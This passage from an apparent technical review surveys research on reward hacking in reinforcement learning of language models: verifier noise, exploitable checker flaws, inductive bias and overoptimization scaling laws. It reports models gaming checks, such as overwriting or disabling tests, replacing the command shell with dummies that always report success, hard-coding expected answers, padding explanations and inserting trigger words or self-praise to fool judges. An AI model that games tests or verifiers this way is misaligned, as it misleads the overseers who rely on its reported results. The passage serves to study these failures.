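If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (b = 0.1), wrong answers earn 0.2 on average and right ones 0.9. A policy that is right half the time then averages 0.55, and one that is right 60% of the time averages 0.62. As long as a + b is below 1, the more accurate policy always has the higher average, even though the verifier misjudges many individual answers. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, this proxy therefore isn't hackable. This assumes that a and b are the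 same for every prompt and output, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue of real verifiers.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, the factor 1 − a − b also determines how training proceeds. When it is positive, random errors mainly slow learning. When it is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when it is negative, training makes wrong answers more common.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, sampling 16 programs per problem. With a chosen probability, the noise level, they reversed every test result for all 16 programs, and they made a new random draw each time the problem came up. They then scored the model with the correct tests on 90 other problems. Without noise, it scored 0.890 late in training.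 Noise of up to 20% lowered this score by less than one percentage point, and 30% noise lowered it by 2.0 points. At 40% noise, the model's best score fell by about 8 points, and at 50% by about 30.

Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold for tolerable noise, although other researchers often cite their study for a tolerance of up to 15%. At 20% noise, their 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

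The arithmetic of GRPO explains most of this tolerance. Reversing all the results in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A − p × A = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, the updates still point in the right direction on average, but they are 60% of their usual size. A bug that earns reward by chance in one step is more likely to go unrewarded in the next.

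Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild kind of noise, because it either preserves the ranking of the outputs or exactly reverses it. Errors on single outputs scramble the ranking. If one program in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65. If the verifier also accepts one wrong program, both get +1.73. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of results separately for each program or each test, the best scores of two models fell by 3 to 4.6 points, but they ran these settings only once or twice.

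They did not model persistent blind spots in these experiments, but they did replace the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That pattern suggests exploitation, but they ran each judge only once and did not identify an exploit.

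### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and persistent errors. They trained two models for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% of new problems in a single attempt. The table shows the same measure after training.

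| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Always rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Always accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Always accepts outputs containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
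| Always accepts outputs containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

One-sidedness alone did limited damage. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered one model's score by about 3 points and the other's by about 6. Persistence alone also did little damage in the case shown, because the models stopped using the formatting mark. The largest losses came from persistent errors that rewarded wrong answers. Random errors can still lower the final score in a run of fixed length, since a model that learns more slowly may not catch up before training ends. This may be why OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers.

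Models can often learn to get around a checker that persistently rejects correct answers. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

The two trigger words led to different outcomes because the models behaved differently with each. The models put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound solutions. Once nearly every output contained the word, all outputs earned the same reward and learning stopped. With "python", the models wrote something resembling Python code and then made up its result.

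For the three-token triggers mentioned earlier, starting frequency could make a large difference to the outcome of training. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of one starting model's outputs and "let me verify" in 5.9%, and both were somewhat more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When the first phrase was the trigger, the trained model repeated its instructions over and over and solved about 2% of problems. When the second was the trigger, the model never adopted the phrase and solved about 89%.

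A lower error rate can even make the outcome worse. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the models were less accurate than with the full range, especially OLMo. Training probably pushed them to overestimate or underestimate, whereas a model could still aim for the right number when near misses on both sides passed.

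Some persistent, one-sided errors were hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any output whose length was within a certain range, the models mostly failed to hit that range reliably. In most settings, fewer than 30% of wrong answers passed, and the models kept improving at the sums.

### Faulty programs that keep passing

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors, whereas Chuyifei Zhang, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a set of programming tasks used for training. Each task comes with about three tests, and an extension called MBPP+ supplies about 105 more. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 tasks with the same random seeds and computing budget, changing only whether the reward depended on passing the original tests or the extra ones. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other model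 families and registered the main analyses before collecting the data. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

The original tests rewarded faulty programs throughout training. In the first quarter of the main model's training, 14.5% of the programs that earned reward failed the extra tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, with no clear trend. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests than with the stronger ones. But on 292 tasks that the model had not trained on, it scored only 0.20 points lower after training with the original tests than with the stronger ones, and the 95% upper bound on this loss was 0.75 points. For the other two families, the upper bound stayed below 1.5 points, the limit Zhang had set in advance.

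Zhang audited all 2,821 programs from the main model that failed the extra tests and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. Many of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The confirmed share was about 45% in the second family and 63% in the third, which Zhang audited least thoroughly.

In 12% to 14% of the groups in which any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the extra tests. Suspect programs received all the positive advantage in those groups, so it is surprising that they did not become more common.

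Zhang's explanation is that the weak tests selected mistakes the models were already making rather than causing new ones. Suspect programs were about as common at the first step as later. Untrained models made the same characteristic mistakes, and nine of the 11 recurring errors that Zhang examined were at least as common among their suspect programs as among the trained models'. The policy also did not appear to be converging on a trick, since all 55 programs with confirmed bugs in the largest group of recurring errors were different.

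This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments were small. Zhang trained two of the families again for 800 steps on the same 250 short tasks and still found no growth. The data for one, a DeepSeek model, were precise enough to make a steady rise unlikely, but the experiment on the other, a Llama model, had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. A more capable model might learn to tailor its programs to weak tests, as one of General Reasoning's agents did when it stored a compiler's results in a table.

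Losses on some tasks could also be larger than the small average loss. On unseen tasks where the original tests were known to be weak, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests than after training on the stronger ones. In the second family, training on the original tests gave a result 1.4 points better, so it is unclear whether the weak tests caused either difference.

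### Seven imperfect verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven imperfect verifiers on a task whose true reward could be computed exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. A program could work out exactly which features mattered to the decision, and the true reward was high when an explanation cited those features and no others.

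The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against each verifier and scored it on 96 new requests. Its score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | How it judges explanations | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Correctly | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision, ignoring any extra ones | 0.667, 0.639 |
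| Recall only | Rewards relevant features, with no penalty for irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 |
| Noisy | Misreads whether each feature was cited 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678 and 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
| Coarse | Treats certain related features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Uses a version of the rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
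| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The model exploited only the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, in both cases by citing extra features in its explanations. An explanation that cites every feature always includes the relevant ones, and neither verifier penalizes irrelevant ones. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of features cited rose from between five and six to 7.5 in one and 8.6 in the other. One explanation late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and scored 1.00 on the proxy but 0.55 on the true reward.

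The outcome-only verifier was even worse at recognizing good explanations, but it gave the model nothing to exploit. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

Noise did more harm here than in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, but the percentages aren't comparable. A verifier that misreads each of ten features 15% of the time makes at least one mistake in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10). The model did not learn to exploit these mistakes, but they obscured much of what it could have learned.

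The other three verifiers did little or no damage. They often gave the wrong score, but they usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO learns from comparisons within a group. One of the two runs with the coarse verifier ended slightly below the range the researchers had set for a harmless result.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier "optimistic" if it overrates explanations on average. Optimism alone doesn't make a verifier exploitable. The outcome-only verifier was also optimistic, and the coarse one slightly so. The researchers attribute the exploitation to optimism about a behaviour that the policy can reach.

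The sufficiency verifier did less damage when the researchers rebuilt the experiment with different software and hardware. It still lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. In three of the ten runs, the loss was within two standard errors of zero.

### Paying by accident and being climbed

In Zhang's experiment, the models gained reward from a loophole by accident. They made mistakes, some of which passed the tests, and the share that passed stayed about the same. In the runs with "python" and with padding, each rewarded use of the loophole during training made the next more likely, until the exploit affected most outputs.

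Training could reinforce padding because a padded explanation can score higher than a concise one, and padding works for any request. But a buggy program scores no higher than a correct one, and its bug seldom helps with another task.

In their review, Gupta and Joshi found that harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. Errors that a policy cannot exploit may still do harm. In one study they review, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. These errors were persistent but not one-sided, because the verifier rejected right answers as well as accepting wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

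The same flaw can lead to exploitation in one training run and not in another. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong outputs containing "python" only half the time instead of every time, their models no longer exploited the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. Right answers still passed every time, so as the models improved, using "python" probably came to earn less than the average reward. They also tried the original rule on a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had no flaw.

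## Inductive bias: which behaviours a learner takes up

Training may make only one of two behaviours common, even when both earn the same reward and are equally easy for the policy to try. The learner's inductive bias determines which one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent learned to run right.

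Exploration determines which behaviours the policy samples, while inductive bias affects which of the rewarded ones become more frequent. The two effects are hard to separate, because the earlier training that made a behaviour likely may also have made it easy to strengthen. The clearest comparisons are between two behaviours that the policy already produces often, since it has no trouble finding either.

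### Two formats for the same answer

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematical text that included worked solutions in several recognizable formats. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school maths problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer in any format. One format usually became dominant within the first pass through the problems. In most runs, this was the format that had been most accurate at the start.

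In two of their runs, different solution formats took over despite similar starting shares. In the first, the model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in that of another, TinyGSM, but TinyGSM's format took over. For the second run, the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the model's original training data. TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format took over, and the model ended up less accurate than in the first run.

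Starting frequency would have predicted OpenMathInstruct1 in both runs and starting accuracy would have predicted TinyGSM in both, so neither explains why the outcome changed. The extra training data may have made one format easier to improve, which would not show up in a count of formats before reinforcement learning.

The format a model settled on also depended on its size. After training on the same mixture of three datasets, a model with 150 million parameters settled on TinyGSM's short programs, while one with a billion settled on solutions in ordinary language, although these had been its rarest format. All of these were legitimate ways of answering, so the evidence about exploits is indirect, but it is consistent with the result from *Countdown-Code* in which one model always overrode the test and another always changed the target.

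### Biases planted in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploits directly with a testbed called CHERRL. One language-model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. A second judge looked for a single feature that had nothing to do with quality, and the proxy reward was

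proxy = quality score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, a warm or blessing tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed structure. The researchers paired each feature with two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, and trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in each of the eight settings.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the proxy and the quality score had diverged and the feature appeared in a sizeable share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The model exploited the bias in six settings, but it never took up the warm tone in the instruction task or the fixed structure in the health task. They attribute this to the rarity of those features in those tasks, which would make it a failure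 of exploration.

To explain the timing in the other six, they measured whether each feature tended to accompany good answers, meaning those with a quality score above 0.5. Their measure is the odds ratio. Suppose self-praise appears in 11 of 100 good answers and 19 of 100 others:

| | With self-praise | Without | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 11 | 89 | 11/89 = 0.124 |
| Other answers | 19 | 81 | 19/81 = 0.235 |

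The odds ratio is 0.124 / 0.235, or about 0.53. A ratio of 1 would mean that the feature was equally common in good and bad answers, and a ratio above 1 would mean that it was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 training steps, before any of the exploits had taken hold.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
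| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |

On each task, features that correlated with good answers became common earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewarding quality also reinforces these features, so they spread even before their own bonuses have much effect. Self-praise tended to appear in weaker answers, so rewarding quality discouraged it.

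Self-praise differs greatly from the other features, but the smaller differences in the table may mean little. The researchers repeated two settings, structure on the instruction task and particular words on the health task, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Structure now had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet it took hold more than 180 steps later. The ratio also depends on the measurement period. For structure with the original bonus, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. The experiment also did not hold the features' starting frequency constant, so self-praise may have taken hold late partly because it was rare.

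A learner can eventually take up a feature even if it comes with bad answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* models the growth of hacking as the sum of a direct effect from the reward that hacks earn and a spillover from the reinforcement of correct answers. In one constructed case, the spillover worked against hacking, but the direct effect was stronger. Acceptance and correctness rose together at first, then correctness fell while acceptance kept rising, so good early progress doesn't rule out a slow exploit.

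In CHERRL, the self-praise exploit was the slowest to start and the most harmful. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 33.3 after training without a planted bias, 27.3 with the structure or word bias, and 23.7 with the self-praise bias. On the health benchmark, it scored 47.4 without a bias, 43 to 44 with the tone or word bias, and 36.1 with the self-praise bias.

### Exploits that are hard to produce

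After onset, most of the exploits spread quickly, but the fixed structure did not. Wang and colleagues suspected that the structure was hard for the model to write, so they prompted the untrained model for each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with particular words, 99% of the time with the warm tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the structure.

A larger bonus did not make the structure spread faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The favoured words in the health task went from 20% to 60% in under 30 steps at every bonus size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of producing an exploit limits its growth more than the size of the reward does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight answers have the feature and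 all eight are otherwise equally good, the advantages are the same whether the bonus is 0.3 or 1.0.

### Able to hack, but not inclined to

Difficulty doesn't explain every exploit that fails to spread. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether a program really works. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the hardest, the submitted program replaces the test inputs with ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

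EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many variations of this set-up. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this overstates the hacking, because much of the gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier's weaker tests missed.

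The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find the new exploits, each finding about 35% when instructed to hack. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI speculates that the same reluctance explains the slow learning during reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the reinforcement-learning runs used smaller Qwen models, and EleutherAI had not yet trained GPT-OSS the same way for comparison. Qwen models also learned several exploits through reinforcement learning in experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues. Those exploits were short strings or phrases that worked on any problem, whereas EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit required different behaviour on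 different problems.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on hackable coding environments without telling either that hacks existed. Both learned to hack reliably. In the same set of synthetic tasks, GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or read out the expected answers, while Kimi mostly wrote the expected answers directly into its programs. In a set of software-repair tasks, GPT-OSS discovered how to switch off the tests, but Kimi never did. Kimi's bias towards certain exploits is only one possible cause of these differences, because Kimi had also been less likely to hack before training, and the researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for it.

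In the synthetic tasks, both models found an exploit that worked on every task, which was to replace basic programs such as the command shell with dummies that always reported success. The tests differed from task to task, and the designers had thought that no single trick would beat them all. This exploit should have had an advantage over the others, but it did not become dominant. An exploit that works everywhere can remain uncommon while more familiar ones earn enough reward, though Yudelson and Ivanov think this one might have become dominant in a longer run.

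### The pull of the starting policy

One reason why a model's existing habits matter so much is that reinforcement learning usually trains it on its own outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that such on-policy training favours, among all the policies that solve a task, the one closest to the starting policy. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is

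KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. A policy pays a high price, in this measure, for making a very unlikely output common.

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 8% of the time and uses an exploit 2% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. The other 90% of its outputs earn nothing. It can reach a perfect score in many ways:

| Final policy | KL divergence from the start |
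|---|---|
| 80% correct, 20% exploit | 2.30 |
| All correct | 2.53 |
| All exploit | 3.91 |

The closest policy drops the unrewarded outputs and keeps the other two in their original ratio of four to one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully rewarded policy that the model can represent. It does so without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original policy.

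They also tested what causes the effect, using a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions. Two methods were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own answers, and two learned from other answers. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. At the same accuracy, both on-policy methods had moved the model less far from its starting point than the other two, whether or not they used wrong answers. The study was about why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than fine-tuning does. It didn't involve exploits, so applying its results to them is an inference.

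The pull towards the start mostly settles ties. For training with an explicit KL penalty of strength β, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the best policy as

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Two outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio. But if the exploit's reward is 0.5 higher than a correct answer's and β is 0.1, its odds relative to the correct answer rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. An exploit that starts out a quarter as common as the correct answer ends up about 37 times as common. A model's initial tendencies can therefore keep an exploit with the same reward in the minority, but they give little lasting protection against one with a higher reward that the model samples.

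Real training doesn't preserve ratios this neatly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one format usually displaced the rest, although a tenfold stronger KL penalty preserved some of the others. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models instead learned to match each of two reasoning styles to the problems it suited. The share of each style then followed the mix of training problems, so a behaviour may become common because it suits many of the prompts, even if the learner has no general bias towards it.

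A learner can also build a new behaviour from steps it already has. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), models combined elementary steps into shortcuts that their original training had not taught them as complete strategies. Models whose original training had put less weight on the key steps never did so reliably. An exploit could likewise be close to the starting policy because the policy already produces its parts, even if it has never combined them.

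### Settling on the first thing that pays

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models in small grid worlds, including a simple boat race. Agents received a visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measured real progress round the track. An agent could collect the visible reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow instead of doing laps. The prompt described neither the goal nor the reward.

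Four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters all learned to step back and forth. The two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training in the grid. Its hidden score was about 48, but its visible reward was only about 24. Laps and back-and-forth stepping therefore gave nearly the same visible reward, and the trained models learned the behaviour they found immediately.

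Çağatan and Zhao say that the trained models never sampled complete laps. They attribute this to the models' competence, since a model that can read the grid heads for the nearest reward and so never completes a lap by chance, as a less capable agent might. GRPO then makes the behaviour hard to change, because a group of equally rewarded attempts produces no update.

The researchers tried several remedies, mostly in another grid where a shortcut was penalised only when a supervisor was present. Prompting the model to consider unexplored areas delayed its use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Neither a longer record of its own moves nor more precise rewards for individual steps made a difference. The researchers also rewarded the model for varying its choice of words, which is a common way to encourage exploration but a poor way to find an alternative that takes many consistent moves,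 because it varies only single tokens. A small bonus had no effect, and one ten times larger made the model incoherent.

A model can settle on a bad strategy even when the reward has no loophole. In a third grid, the reward matched what the designers wanted, but smaller models learned to walk into the water. The models lost a point for each step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering without finding the goal. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs did not.

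### Does training make agents seek reward?

An agent that settles on a familiar strategy may ignore a much larger reward elsewhere. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a general argument from this kind of observation. Turner's target is the belief that training will naturally produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods and runs roughly as follows:

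1. Reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations, and strengthens the internal computations behind them.
2. Training can strengthen only computations that took place. If a robot earns reward for binning rubbish while its network is responding to rubbish and bins, training strengthens those responses. It doesn't add thoughts about reward.
3. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy require far more exploration than a real agent does. A person doesn't become addicted to a drug that they have never taken, however rewarding it would be.
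4. By the time the robot understands that pressing its own reward button would bring reward, it already has other aims. It judges the plan by those aims, and pressing the button would train it to stop binning rubbish.
5. An agent therefore need not seek reward that it has never collected, and will probably not make reward its main aim.

Turner replies to the objection that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward. The agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin is an example.

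The first three premises fit how policy-gradient training works. The fourth is more speculative, because it assumes an agent that foresees how training would change it and wants to avoid the change. The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. Frequent reward hacking doesn't refute Turner, because a model can hard-code the answers to a test without caring about reward. An agent can also try an exploit that has never brought it reward if training on something similar makes the attempt more likely, as when Denison and colleagues' model edited its own reward code.

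The fourth premise is more doubtful for language models. They are trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so from the first attempt they can reason about how a task is scored. If that reasoning leads to reward, the first premise implies that training will strengthen it. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed pretrained language models.

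Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were rewarded, graded or overseen as reinforcement learning on capabilities went on. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test in which the instructions asked for one thing and a hint suggested that an odd number would earn the reward. A late training checkpoint followed the hint more often than an earlier one did. The same was true when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss". When told that humans would review its reasoning, the model followed the hint less often but did not stop entirely.

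The model in this test responded to a description of reward rather than to reward it had already collected there. It is less clear whether the model pursued reward for its own sake. A researcher who worked on the test wrote in the comments below the post that nobody could yet distinguish this from pursuing reward as a means to something else.

Yudelson and Ivanov found a weaker drive in their trained models. In an unfamiliar maze task, a model could have searched the file system, found the code that calculated its reward and exploited a flaw in it. The models seldom looked, but succeeded when they did. Yudelson and Ivanov think that training had taught the models specific tricks and some willingness to use them, but little persistence in searching for new ones.

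## Optimization strength: longer training, more samples, larger models

A policy's starting habits influence which exploits it takes up, but stronger optimization can override them. Researchers measure optimization strength in at least four ways:

- training steps, or how often the optimizer has updated the policy
- samples, or how many outputs the verifier scores
- distance, or how far the policy has moved from its starting point, usually given as the KL divergence
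- capability, or what the model is able to do, which depends on its size and on how finely it can observe and act

These usually rise together, since a longer run scores more samples and moves the policy further, but they can come apart. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This takes no training steps, yet it changes which answers users see. The distance it covers is

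KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so 1,000 samples per prompt give a distance of about 6, and 60,000 give only about 10. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they added a large enough penalty on distance, the policy stopped moving away although training continued. In their experiments a larger policy also moved less far than a smaller one in the same number of steps.

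Distance is also an imperfect measure, because a policy's wording can change a lot without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can have a large effect.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of whether more capable agents do more reward hacking. It used nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulators. Three simulated traffic with a few self-driving cars, an epidemic in which the agent set the level of social distancing, and a diabetic patient to whom the agent gave insulin. The fourth was the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

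| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
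| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of parameters in the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. They also varied other capabilities, each in one simulator. Giving the self-driving cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

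The sudden drops came with changes in strategy. When the traffic proxy was average speed, small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Above a certain size, the networks kept the car on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues later used this exploit to illustrate their definition of hacking. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. That kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but people faced restrictions before they could see much sign of infection, which Pan and colleagues counted as a political drawback.

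Pan and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on trends in smaller models to predict what larger ones will do. Their examples support this, although some of the five cases in which true reward fell are less clear than others. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Whether that is reward hacking depends on how much the patient can afford to pay for the lower risk.

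The Riverraid results also show that different kinds of optimization strength can have different effects. Larger networks did not game the proxy that underweighted smooth movement, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on this proxy for longer, the agent's true reward rose at first and then fell. With the proxy that penalized shooting, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, but larger networks generally earned more true reward.

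### Later evidence on model size

Experiments with language models have found a weaker effect of size. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started better and gained less from training, but each policy's true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its initial policy, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same for both.

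Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak verifier. In all three, about 39% of newly earned credit was undeserved at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points.

These results don't contradict Pan and colleagues' findings, because the largest model in each study was only about five times the size of the smallest. The language models had also learned a great deal before reinforcement learning, while a small traffic network may be unable to represent the better exploit. Any of the language models could write a vague answer that a lenient judge would accept. Size probably matters more for exploits that take skill, such as storing a compiler's results in a table.

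### True reward against distance

To measure how true reward changes with distance, Gao and colleagues needed more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, without a distance penalty in the main runs.

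The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains fade and reverse. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so the true reward began to decline later.

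The formulas summarize data and do not follow from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence that true reward rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for a particular formula.

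### Finding the peak

Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.45 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, not Gao and colleagues' estimates. The true reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero.

For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α / 2β = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2

This is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples per prompt to reach. The true reward at that divergence is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8.

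For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1) = e² ≈ 7.4

The KL divergence is then about 55 and the true reward about 1.1.

| KL divergence | Samples needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
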